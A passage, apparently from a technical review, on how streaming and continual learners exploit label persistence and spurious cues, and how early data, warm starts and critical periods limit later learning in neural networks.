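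Žliobaitė and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, giving the classifier the last label as an extra input. Both approaches greatly improved ordinary classifiers on Elec2, but the improved classifiers did only about as well as the no-change predictor or slightly better.

The no-change predictor is a sensible forecast for someone who can see the current price and needs to know whether the price will be above average in half an hour. It becomes a spurious solution when researchers take its score as evidence of adaptation to drift, or when engineers move a learner that depends on it to a setting where labels arrive late.

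### Labels that arrive late

The effect of delay is easy to calculate for two equally common labels that persist with probability 0.85. If the newest known label is k steps old, copying it is right with probability

½(1 + 0.7ᵏ),

because each step multiplies the advantage over guessing by 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7. When labels arrive at once, the newest is one step old and copying scores 85%. If it is two steps old the score is 74.5%, at five steps it is 58%, and at ten steps 51%.

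A classifier that uses only the inputs might be right 75% of the time, however late the labels arrive. With immediate labels, it would be ten percentage points less accurate than copying the last available label. The two would be equally accurate with a delay of two steps, and the classifier would be 17 points ahead with a delay of five. A test with immediate labels would therefore rank them in the opposite order from a deployment with a five-step delay.

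Electricity use follows a daily cycle, and the correlation between labels in Elec2 peaks every 48 records, or once a day. A label that is exactly a day old can therefore be more useful than a more recent one.

Žliobaitė and colleagues mention three options for a learner that relies on the last label when that label hasn't arrived: it could use an older label, use its own last prediction, or combine them. They leave these options to future research. Using the prediction is risky. Suppose the learner applies the correction above, and the inputs never give either label a probability of more than 80%. With true labels, it always repeats the last one and is right 85% of the time. If it substitutes its own last prediction, no input is strong enough to change its answer, so it repeats its first prediction forever and is right half the time. The decision-directed receiver fails in a similar way.

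A learner would avoid this if it carried forward a probability instead of only a label. If it assigned UP a probability of 100% and then received two inputs in a row that each favoured DOWN by 80% to 20%, it would switch to DOWN on the second, because the first would already have lowered the probability of UP.

### Near-future accuracy in streams of photographs

Neural networks trained on photographs in upload order can also exploit label persistence. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, examined two large datasets. CGLM has 460,000 pictures of 10,788 landmarks, and CLOC has 39 million pictures that a network must assign to one of 713 places. Researchers had been comparing methods by online accuracy, another name for test-then-train accuracy.

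A classifier that never looks at the pictures reached an online accuracy of 50% on the landmarks by repeating the last label, compared with a random baseline of 0.01%. On the places, it reached 17% by predicting the most common of the last ten labels, compared with a random baseline of 2%. This probably works because people upload several pictures from the same trip together.

To exploit these runs, Hammoud and colleagues then built OverAdapt, a network that trains only its last layer, and only on the most recent images. They compared it with a network that trains all its layers on a random sample of everything seen so far. Retention in the table is accuracy at the end of the stream on images from its whole history.

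| Network | Landmarks: online | Landmarks: retention | Places: online | Places: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Trained on a sample of all past images | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

OverAdapt has far better online accuracy, although by the end it has lost nearly everything it learned about earlier images. Many researchers had accepted that fast adaptation meant poor retention. Hammoud and colleagues argue that much of this apparent trade-off came from using online accuracy to measure adaptation.

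Their alternative, near-future accuracy, tests the network on images that come a fixed number of positions after the ones it has just trained on. They choose the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which was 256 images for the landmarks and 16,384 for the places. On this measure, the accuracy of networks trained only on recent images fell by about 70% on the landmarks, while networks trained on a sample of the past scored about the same as before and were more accurate.

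The gap works like a delay in the labels, since the network has to predict each image without the labels just before it. In the two-label example, a gap of about ten steps would be enough. With a much longer gap, the data might drift in the meantime, and a good learner would be penalized for not predicting the change, so Hammoud and colleagues use the smallest gap that works. Their measure addresses cues in the order of the labels, and a network can still do well on it while relying on a misleading cue inside the images.

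### Evaluation since then

For more than a decade, researchers have had the tools to check for label copying. MOA, the software that Žliobaitė used, now includes both the no-change predictor and temporal kappa. Researchers still use Elec2, often with immediate labels.

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, a paper on setting the sensitivity of drift alarms, still reported results on Elec2 in 2025. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) describes the dataset as a widely recognised benchmark for drift detection. The error rate of the model in that paper settles at around 14.6% without the abrupt jumps that an earlier study had found, and the paper suggests that the model's ability to adapt may explain this. But the no-change predictor's error rate is 14.7%, so a flat error at that level is weak evidence of adaptation, though the match doesn't prove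 that the model copies labels.

*AIBL* (2026) tests a learner that stores past examples. It rightly reports no recovery times after drifts, because nobody has marked where the drifts in Elec2 are. But it reveals each true label before the next prediction, and it chooses the learner's memory settings on 5,000 records of the same stream. Such tuning can unintentionally favour settings that exploit runs of identical labels.

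*The Window Dilemma* (2026) questions drift detection itself. A detector has to estimate the current concept from a sample of recent data, and in practice nobody can verify every drift it reports. In the paper's experiments, the type of classifier often mattered more than whether the method accounted for drift.

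## Neural networks that keep misleading cues from early tasks

Networks can also rely on misleading cues within the images. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, gives the example of a network that learns to tell cars from bikes when every car in the data is red and every bike is white. Colour is easier to learn than shape and always gives the right answer, so training does little to make the network learn shape. Even correct labels that arrive promptly will not fix this until a white car appears.

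### Spurious and local spurious features

Researchers in continual learning usually divide a stream into tasks, which are periods that each have their own classes or kind of data. Lesort calls a feature, such as a colour or the outline of a wheel, spurious if it separates the classes in the training data but not in the test data. A local spurious feature separates the classes within one task but not across the whole stream.

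Suppose a network first learns to tell horses from cats. Hooves are a perfect cue for that task, but they no longer identify a horse once the next task adds cows. The first images were representative and correctly labelled, so an audit during the first task would have revealed no problem.

To study ordinary spurious features, Lesort sorted the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into means of transport (including horses) and everything else. In each task, he added a 2 × 2 coloured square to the images, with one colour for each group. The colours changed from task to task, and the test images had no squares. After one task in which every image had a square, the network classified images with squares almost perfectly, but its accuracy on images without them was close to chance.

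Lesort used ten tasks to compare fine-tuning (training on each task in turn), rehearsal (replaying 100 stored images per class) and five methods designed to ignore cues that vary between datasets. Rehearsal and fine-tuning did best when 25%, 50% or 75% of the images had a square. When all of them had one, average accuracy stayed below 70%, compared with 96.7% for a network trained without squares. Three of the five methods beat rehearsal in that case, but their results were still far from satisfactory.

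In the 75% condition, three quarters of the images contain a square, always in the right colour for the task. The other 25% have no square, so the network can classify them only by their content. The result therefore does not show that rehearsal can cope with a cue that is wrong a quarter of the time. At 100%, every image has a square. Some networks still found a good solution at some point in the sequence but easily lost it again, so in this case the good solution was the unstable one.

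To study local spurious features, Lesort designed an experiment in which forgetting was impossible. He split each of four image datasets into five tasks with different classes. For each task, he trained a linear classifier on features from a frozen, pretrained network, then froze the classifier too. The classifiers first chose among only the classes of the correct task, then among all the classes. Accuracy was considerably lower in the second test, although no weights had changed.

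A classifier that only compared each image with the average features of each class lost much less accuracy than the linear classifiers, so the difficulty of choosing among more classes does not fully explain their losses. Correcting for differences in the scale of the outputs did not eliminate the gap. Lesort concludes that the linear classifiers relied on local spurious features, and that these are a major cause of losses that researchers usually attribute to forgetting. He reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, so a cause he did not consider could still explain part of the gap.

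### How an easy cue blocks a harder one

Most neural classifiers train on the logistic loss or its version for many classes, cross-entropy. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let f be the network's score. The margin m = y·f is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with confidence. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient with respect to the score has size

1/(1 + eᵐ),

which is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. This is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. At a margin of 4, an example therefore pushes on the score about 28 times less than it did at the start. If the network reached that margin by using a cue, the example also does little to strengthen its response to anything else in the image.

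Suppose every image has a colour cue of strength 3 and a shape feature of strength 1, both of which predict the correct label. The network gives each a weight that starts at 0, and every update raises the colour weight three times as much as the shape weight. When the margin reaches 4, the weights are 1.2 and 0.4, so colour contributes 3.6 of the margin and shape only 0.4. With a step size of 0.01, the shape weight takes about 220,000 updates to reach 1, compared with about 270 without the colour cue.

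Suppose the cue disappears when the margin is 4. The margin drops to 0.4, the gradient jumps to 0.40, and the network starts learning shape quickly. So far the cue has only delayed this learning. But the colour weight stays at 1.2, because each update changes a weight in proportion to its feature, which is now 0 for colour. After about 2,100 more updates, the shape weight reaches 3 and the network classifies every current image correctly. If the cue then points the wrong way in a new image, the margin is 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and the network misclassifies it.

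*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. If sᵢ is the strength of feature i and zⱼ is the trained network's response to feature j, then i starves j when

dzⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0.

They proved that strengthening one of two coupled features of unequal strength weakens the response to the other in a linearised network, a simplified model whose output depends linearly on its weights. They illustrated the problem with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm in itself, but once a network has learned to do so, training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

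Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. In the linearised model, this removes the coupling between features. It would not help in the colour-and-shape example, because every image has the two features in the same proportion, so no update can change the ratio of their weights.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%, and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%, not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned the colour cue but was less confident about it, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour.

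Gradient starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues note that ignoring weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the dominant feature still predicts the label in new data.

### How long the blocking lasts

Later work has confirmed that easy cues slow the learning of harder features, but has also shown that they don't always block it permanently. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s, where they could set the difficulty of both the cue and the true rule. Easier cues and stronger correlations between cue and label slowed the learning of the rule. With unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the rule perfectly, even when the cue agreed with the label 99% of the time. They also kept the cue, mostly in separate neurons.

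LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a stronger result for a two-layer network trained online on the logistic loss. The label depends on whether two inputs are equal, so neither input is informative alone. A third input is a cue that agrees with the label in all but a share λ of examples. The network learns the cue first, exponentially fast, and the growing margins then suppress learning of the true rule. After as much training as it would need to learn the rule without the cue, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. If λ is 1%, its overall error rate stays at about 1%.

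The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. It also covers a limited period of training, so it does not contradict the eventual learning that Qiu and colleagues observed. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a network with a larger, constant share of exceptions, some neurons learned the true rule and others kept the cue.

The size of the gradients explains why exceptions matter so much. If λ is 10%, a network that uses only the cue stops raising its confidence at a margin of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. There, each exception has a gradient of 0.9 and each ordinary example a gradient of 0.1, so the exceptions pull nine times as hard but are nine times as rare. Both groups still favour the true rule. In an idealised version with one neuron, the response to that rule then grows at the rate

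R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ).

Cutting the exceptions from 10% to 1% makes this growth about four times slower, and cutting them to 0.1% makes it 29 times slower. Real networks can rely on the cue for even longer. In one simulation with 100 inputs and 10% exceptions, the cue remained dominant throughout the run.

### Bias that passes between tasks

In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) tested whether a network carries a cue from one task into others where it is useless. In one of their datasets, most training images of some classes were in colour and most images of the others were grey. They could vary this imbalance from 50% (no cue) to 99%. To measure reliance on the cue, they took the test images a network classified correctly, switched only the colour, and measured the share it then got wrong, called the bias-flipped misclassification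 rate, or flip rate.

Lee and colleagues trained networks on two tasks, only the first of which had the cue. The networks were more biased on the second task than if both tasks had been balanced. Plain fine-tuning transferred some bias on two of three datasets. Methods that prevent forgetting mostly transferred more, and the transfer increased when they were tuned to preserve more of the old network.

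Bias also passed backward. When only the second task had the cue, learning it made the network more biased on the first, especially if the network changed freely. Adjusting how much the network preserves therefore cannot prevent both kinds of transfer. The backward effect did not appear in the experiment with watermarks on ImageNet photographs, apparently because the network tended to assign old images to new classes anyway.

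The forward effect persisted through nine further balanced tasks, especially in networks tuned for stability. In a sequence of five tasks, the effect also accumulated, and the flip rate on the last, balanced task rose with the number of earlier tasks that had the cue.

Their remedy, Group-class Balanced Greedy Sampling (BGS), stores equal numbers of images for each combination of class and cue. After the last task, it retrains only the network's final layer on these images. The table gives the results in per cent over ten tasks with varying amounts of bias, using 2,000 stored images.

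| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with BGS | Flip rate | Flip rate with BGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.5 | 47.4 | 52.0 | 30.4 |
| EWC (protects important weights) | 35.6 | 49.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 |
| PackNet (freezes earlier weights) | 47.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| LWF (preserves earlier outputs) | 59.6 | 66.9 | 28.0 | 16.8 |
| ER (replays stored images) | 60.8 | 65.0 | 25.5 | 17.6 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because ER already stored 2,000 images without BGS. Adding BGS cut its flip rate by nearly a third. On photographs of faces, BGS reduced bias by less and lowered accuracy slightly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the network's internal features can remain biased, and that BGS requires knowing which images have the cue.

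### Why low forgetting can be a bad sign

Researchers usually judge a continual learner by its average accuracy over all tasks and by its forgetting, which is the loss of accuracy on old tasks. A network can do better on both measures by keeping a misleading cue. Suppose the cue agrees with the label in 95% of the test images of an old task. One network relies on the cue and scores 95% both before and after training on later tasks, so its forgetting is zero. A second network starts the same way but later replaces the cue with shape features that are right 90% of the time, so its forgetting is five points. If the cue then becomes uninformative, the first network drops to 50% and the second stays at 90%.

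Methods that prevent forgetting can, by design, preserve a network's early reliance on a misleading cue. EWC, for example, estimates how much each weight affects the network's predictions and penalises changes to the most important ones. Lesort points out that in a network that relies on a cue, those weights encode the cue. In the ten-task experiment by Lee and colleagues, networks trained with and without a biased first task had roughly equal accuracy on the last task, although their flip rates differed.

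*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) reports a similar problem in methods meant to preserve a network's reasoning as well as its answers. These methods store a saliency map for an image, which marks the pixels that most influenced the prediction, and penalise the network if its map for that image later changes. If the network was already relying on the background when it produced the map, the penalty keeps it doing so. The stored map is a training target that the network produced itself, like DroidEvolver's pseudo-labels, even though the class labels are all correct.

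### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

Psychologists use "Einstellung effect" for a habit of solving problems in a familiar way that prevents people from finding a better one. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, look for a counterpart in neural networks. They compare a continual learner, which has trained on an earlier task, with a baseline that trains on the new task from scratch. Their Einstellung Rigidity Index has three parts, all measured on the classes that have a suspected cue:

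- Adaptation delay: AD = E(continual) − E(scratch), where E is the number of passes through the new data needed to reach a chosen accuracy.
- Performance deficit: PD = A(scratch) − A(continual), where A is the final accuracy with the cue visible.
- Relative reliance on the cue: SFR = Δ(continual) − Δ(scratch), where Δ is a network's accuracy with the cue visible minus its accuracy with the cue masked.

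Suppose a continual learner reaches the chosen accuracy after 8 passes and the baseline after 20, a delay of −12 passes. Their final accuracies are 82% and 80%, a deficit of −2 points. By these usual measures, earlier training has helped. But masking the cue lowers the continual learner's accuracy to 55% and the baseline's to 75%, so the relative reliance is 27 − 5 = 22 points. Gu and Shi treat this combination of fast learning, no deficit and greater reliance on the cue as the warning sign.

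In Gu and Shi's experiment, a network first learned eight broad classes of photographs from CIFAR-100 and then four new ones. Every image in two of the new classes had a 4 × 4 magenta patch in its top left corner. For the masked test, they painted the patch black. They compared fine-tuning with four methods that prevent forgetting: online EWC, DER++ (which replays stored images along with the network's earlier outputs), GPM (which avoids updates that would disturb earlier tasks) and DGR (which replays artificial images from a generative model). The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over four runs, and the index in percentage points.

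| Method | Patch visible | Patch masked | Deficit | Relative reliance | New classes without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 62.8 | 60.8 | – | – | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.0 | 69.5 | 2.8 | −11.5 | 79.3 |
| Online EWC | 60.6 | 69.1 | 2.2 | −10.5 | 80.4 |
| DER++ | 60.1 | 67.6 | 2.7 | −9.5 | 79.6 |
| GPM | 60.2 | 69.4 | 2.6 | −11.2 | 79.2 |
| DGR | 38.1 | 50.2 | 24.7 | −14.1 | 73.0 |

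The warning sign did not appear. The baseline used the patch slightly, while all five continual learners did better without it. Gu and Shi suggest that their earlier, patch-free training steered them towards features of the objects themselves. They also generally reached moderate accuracies sooner than the baseline. DGR was the exception, and its poor results may reflect artificial memories that left it too little freedom to learn the new classes. (One passage of the paper gives most methods a negative deficit, which contradicts its own table.)

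The patch appeared only in the second task, so this experiment could not show that networks keep a misleading cue from an early task. It does show how the index works, and it fits the idea that training on clean data first can protect a network. A direct test would put the patch in the first task and measure reliance on it once it was no longer informative, as Lee and colleagues did with colour.

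The design has other limits. Both patched classes had the same patch, so a network could use it to rule out other classes but not to tell the two apart. The black square may not be neutral, since no network had trained on one. The four continual learners other than DGR ended within a point of the 60% threshold that defined the delay, so small fluctuations decided when or whether they crossed it. Their deficits were only two or three points, and EWC's standard deviation was larger than its deficit.

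The masking test also works only if someone already suspects a particular cue. For unknown cues, Gu and Shi propose covering the most influential pixels or replacing the background, with masks in random places as a control. They caution that such masks can bias the result. Covering the most influential part of a bird will lower accuracy even if the network has learned what it should.

### What the remedies require

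Pretraining on trusted data does not require anyone to describe the misleading cue. When Lesort started from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, the coloured squares had almost no effect. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also found that features learned from clean data made networks more robust. But in Lesort's second experiment, pretrained features did not prevent reliance on local spurious features. If hooves are enough to separate the current classes, the final classifier can rely on hooves however good the pretrained features are. Rehearsal can help in this case because it trains the classifier on old and new classes together.

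Retraining the last layer, as BGS does, requires images in which the cue and the class are balanced. According to Qiu and colleagues, it can work because the cue and the true rule occupy largely separate neurons, so the last layer can reduce the influence of one group. In the vision models of the 2025 localization study, however, shortcut learning involved the whole network. Earlier layers mostly encoded the cue, and later ones lost useful features that a new last layer would then be unable to use.

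Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024), in *BiasPruner*, remove the units that contribute most to learning spurious features and keep a separate subnetwork for each medical imaging task. They regard this as useful forgetting. Elisha and colleagues instead use a language model to list visible parts of each class, such as a curved beak, and a segmentation model to find those parts in stored images. They then train the network to base its predictions on those regions. They report better accuracy and less forgetting than a wide range of other methods on five benchmarks. These target regions do not depend on the network's past mistakes, but the method relies on the misleading cue lying outside the listed parts, since a network could still learn to associate cars with the color red by looking only at their doors.

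Other remedies try to find the exceptions automatically. They train a first network briefly, assume it has learned mainly the cue, and give extra weight to the examples it gets wrong. Qiu and colleagues show that this can fail completely when a network learns the cue and the true rule at the same time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) adds that a single score per example cannot measure the strength of the cue and the useful feature separately.

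| Remedy | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Stored images, some without the cue | Does poorly when every image has the cue |
| Trusted pretraining | A clean, related dataset | Does not prevent local spurious features |
| Spectral decoupling | Tuning, but no label for the cue | The network still learns the cue |
| BGS | A label for the cue on stored images | Earlier layers can stay biased |
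| Concept guidance | A list of relevant parts and a way to find them | Misses cues on those parts |

Spectral decoupling appears to require the least from the operator, but Pezeshki and colleagues tuned it and its competitors on the coloured digits with access to the test environment, where the cue usually indicated the wrong class. They warn that such access is not realistic in general. An operator whose current images all follow the cue has nothing comparable to tune on, and labelling more of those images would not help. The operator would need new images that don't follow the cue, such as photographs of white cars.

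## Neural networks limited by the data they saw first

Early data can limit a network even when they contain no misleading cue and every label is right. Suppose a company collects new photographs every day. Its engineers can train a new network on all the photographs so far, or save time with a warm start, which means continuing from yesterday's weights. A warm start can limit the network even though most of the data are the same as yesterday's.

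### Half the data first

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split image datasets into two random halves. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, then on both halves together, and compared it with a network trained on both halves from the start. The halves came from the same source, so there was no drift. The table gives accuracy in per cent on held-out images from CIFAR-10. SGD and Adam are two standard rules for updating a network's weights.

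| Model and update rule | First half only | First half, then both | Both from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SGD | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| ResNet, Adam | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Adam | 36.0 | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 37.9 | 39.6 | 40.5 |

The ResNet, a deep image network, reached the maximum accuracy on its training images with or without a warm start, so engineers could not detect the problem from training accuracy. A labelled audit wouldn't reveal it either, because with Adam it would show accuracy rising from 70.5% to 74.4%, which looks like progress. Engineers would have to train a second network from scratch to discover that 78.0% was possible.

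The multilayer perceptron, a simpler network, gained almost nothing from the second half of the data after a warm start. Logistic regression, a linear model, lost less than a point. Its loss has only one minimum, so where it starts should not affect where it ends up.

The harm from a warm start also depended on the task. With Adam, the ResNet lost 6.4 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only 0.1 on photographs of house numbers. When CIFAR-10 images were added 1,000 at a time and the network continued from its previous weights each time, the gap widened as the data accumulated. Training on the first half of the data for even a few epochs (passes through the training data) did damage.

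### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams suspect that unequal gradients are to blame. A warm-started network already fits the old images, so they produce almost no gradient, and the new images dominate the updates. Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes every weight θ before each new round of training:

θ ← λθ + p, with p drawn from N(0, σ²).

The factor λ is between 0 and 1, and p is a small amount of random noise. Setting λ = 1 without noise gives an ordinary warm start, while setting λ = 0 erases everything the network had learned.

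In a simple network with L layers, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output scores by λᴸ. This makes the network less confident but leaves its answers unchanged. (The exact result assumes ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and no bias terms or batch normalization.)

If the network has three layers and λ is 0.6, the scores shrink to 0.216 of their old size. An old image with a margin of 6 now has a margin of 1.3, and its gradient with respect to the score rises from 0.0025 to 0.21. A new image with a margin of 0 has a gradient of 0.5 both before and after the scores shrink. The new image's gradient was about 200 times as large as the old image's, and is now only 2.3 times as large.

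In the test with 1,000 images at a time, shrink and perturb with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of training from scratch and took much less time. Ash and Adams also tried simpler remedies, but penalties on large weights did not close the accuracy gap, and shrinking only the last layer did not help. Noise without shrinking raised accuracy to 54.4%, close to the 55.2% from scratch, but training took 165 minutes instead of 34.

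Some warm-started networks with larger learning rates (step sizes) did as well as networks trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights correlated little with their starting weights, so they had apparently forgotten most of the first round of training.

*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the half-then-all test. Shrink and perturb again performed well, and with VGG-16, a larger image network, it sometimes beat training from scratch. Resetting the last layer also worked well, which suggests that fully resetting it can work where shrinking it fails.

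### Blurred images and critical periods

In the warm-start experiments, the early data were incomplete but otherwise normal. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) instead lowered the quality of the early data. They took the idea of a critical period from biology, where it means a stage of early development in which a temporary sensory problem can do permanent harm. If a child's cataract goes untreated during this period, for example, that eye may never regain normal vision, even after later surgery.

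One experiment imitated a cataract by reducing CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again, which removed the fine detail. Networks trained on these blurred images for varying numbers of epochs, then on clear ones for 160 more. Final accuracy fell smoothly as the blurred phase got longer. If that phase lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network was much less accurate than one that had seen only clear images, with up to three times as many errors.

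Blur lasting 40 epochs did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly. Later blur had little or no effect.

The networks recovered fully from some early problems, such as a period of upside-down images or scrambled class names. Replacing every image with random noise did less damage than blurring, even though noise contains no information about the objects. Achille and colleagues explain that blurred images falsely teach the network that the world has no fine detail.

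Their account of the mechanism uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights. They track the total,

tr F = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The average is over images x and labels y drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. If a small change to a weight barely affects the predictions, that weight contributes little.

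During normal training, Fisher information rose quickly and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. The network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same times. A network trained on clear images relied mainly on its middle layers. One trained on blurred images for 100 epochs relied more on its upper layers and continued to do so after the images became clear. If the blur ended earlier, the network could partly reorganize itself.

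Achille and colleagues conclude that the network forms strong connections early and then loses the ability to rearrange them. Their evidence is suggestive but correlational, since they did not change the Fisher information directly to see whether the critical period moved.

They doubt that the blur simply pushes the network towards one bad solution, because the network would then either get stuck there or escape completely, and accuracy would not decline smoothly with the length of the blur. But accuracy could also decline smoothly if there were many solutions the network could settle into, some only slightly worse than others.

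### A race between two pathways

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) found critical periods in a much simpler system. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The whole network therefore computes a linear function, but the weights of successive layers are multiplied together, so a strong pathway learns faster than a weak one.

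Suppose two pathways, like two eyes, both detect the same feature with strengths a and b, and the correct total is 10. If each pathway has D layers that start out equally strong, a grows at the rate

da/dt = D · a^(2 − 2/D) · (10 − a − b),

and b follows the same equation with a and b exchanged. Now block the second pathway at a strength of 0.01 until the first has reached 1, then let both learn. They end up with these strengths:

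| Layers in each pathway | First pathway | Second pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

With one layer, the second pathway nearly catches up, but with three it learns almost nothing, because the first pathway removes the error before the second can grow. Gradient starvation works in a similar way, with an easy cue leaving little error from which to learn a harder one. In simulations by Kleinman and colleagues, early blocking also had a stronger effect in deeper networks, while late blocking had almost no effect.

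The total is 10 in every row, so the network's error doesn't reflect the imbalance. The imbalance matters if the first sensor later fails, or if the second has information that the first lacks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found the same problem in a nonlinear image network with two sensors. The sensors' information only partly overlapped, but early blur in one permanently reduced the network's use of it, even after 180 more epochs with both working.

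In another experiment, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether early training harms predictions for new cases. They trained networks on one table of numbers, then had them fill in a simpler 100 × 100 table from 2,000 known entries. Longer training on the first table made two- and three-layer networks worse at predicting the second table's missing entries. This harm disappeared when 3,000 or 4,000 entries were known. The first task therefore did lasting damage only when the later data were consistent with several solutions.

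### Raising the learning rate again

Step size may also explain critical periods. In the main experiment by Achille and colleagues, the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs it was about 5% of its original value. A network that first saw clear images at that point had to learn from them in much smaller steps. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, and took this as evidence that the falling rate was not the cause. But their constant rate was only 0.001, one fiftieth of the starting rate in the main experiment. Ash and Adams also used 0.001 in their main comparison.

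Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage from warm-starting and from blurred images with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, then reset the learning rate to its initial value when the full, clear data arrived. This eliminated the gap from warm-starting and made the gap from blurring much smaller. Restarting at a higher learning rate gave better results. These findings contradict the original claim that no amount of further training could undo the damage, though further training at a low learning rate may still fail.

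Pawlak's paper is a short preprint on one type of network and one dataset. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also finds that raising the effective learning rate can restore much of a network's early ability to learn features. However, Ash and Adams found that a high rate can erase useful learning.

The type of early damage also matters. Pawlak tested corruptions at moderate strength and found no lasting harm from changes in brightness, a loss of less than two points from fog, frost or snow, and larger losses from pixelation or frosted-glass distortion. Starting with only 1,000 clear images, 2% of the dataset, did more harm than any of these corruptions. A new classifier may therefore be at greater risk from a shortage of early examples than from poor image quality.

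Pawlak also corrupted the images of only some classes. The networks later confused those classes with the others, even when overall accuracy remained high, so an operator would have to measure errors separately for each class to notice the problem. Pawlak considers raising the learning rate less effective in this case.

*One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) points out that earlier work showed critical periods come early, but not at exactly which epoch. That question remains open, as does whether some early blur might be useful. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) cites a hypothesis that infants' poor eyesight helps them learn to recognize whole objects by encouraging the brain to combine information from larger areas.

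### Loss of plasticity

Warm-starting and critical periods concern the effect of particular early data, whereas loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new, usually over many tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a preprint related to a 2024 paper by Dohare and colleagues, demonstrated this decline on a sequence of thousands of image classification tasks. The preprint's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few little-used units while the rest of the network trains normally.

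The same preprint discusses primacy bias in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions. Primacy bias is the finding that early learning can harm later learning. The preprint suggests that loss of plasticity may be the cause, since the data keep changing as the system's behaviour changes.

Researchers draw the boundaries between warm-starting, critical periods and plasticity loss differently. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* counts warm-starting as a form of plasticity loss in which the network can still fit its training data but does worse on new data. One reason to treat critical periods as separate from plasticity loss is that linear networks can have critical periods, as Kleinman and colleagues showed, but several papers cited in *FIRE* (2026) find that these networks do not lose plasticity. *Plastic Learning with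 Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes these critical periods to competition between pathways after researchers deliberately impair one.

### Gradual change and larger models

Most tests of plasticity switch abruptly from one task to the next. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, compared abrupt and gradual changes. In one test, a network had to memorize random labels for images of handwritten digits, and the labels changed with each task. With abrupt changes, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. This failure is obvious from training accuracy, unlike the damage from a warm start.

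When Liu and Mou changed the labels in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Steps of 50% helped much less. They explain that a small change moves each valley in the loss landscape only slightly, so the network can follow it. They prove this for an idealized case in which every change is small enough to leave the network in the same valley. The self-labelling malware detector in the earlier example held up under small shifts for a similar reason.

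The method of changing the labels may explain part of the benefit. Halfway between two tasks, the training target gave every class the same probability, which made the network less confident in the old labels, much as shrink and perturb does. But gradually replacing old examples with new ones, which has no such halfway stage, also preserved plasticity in tests on artificial text. Shrink and perturb worked well on the text but was unreliable on the images.

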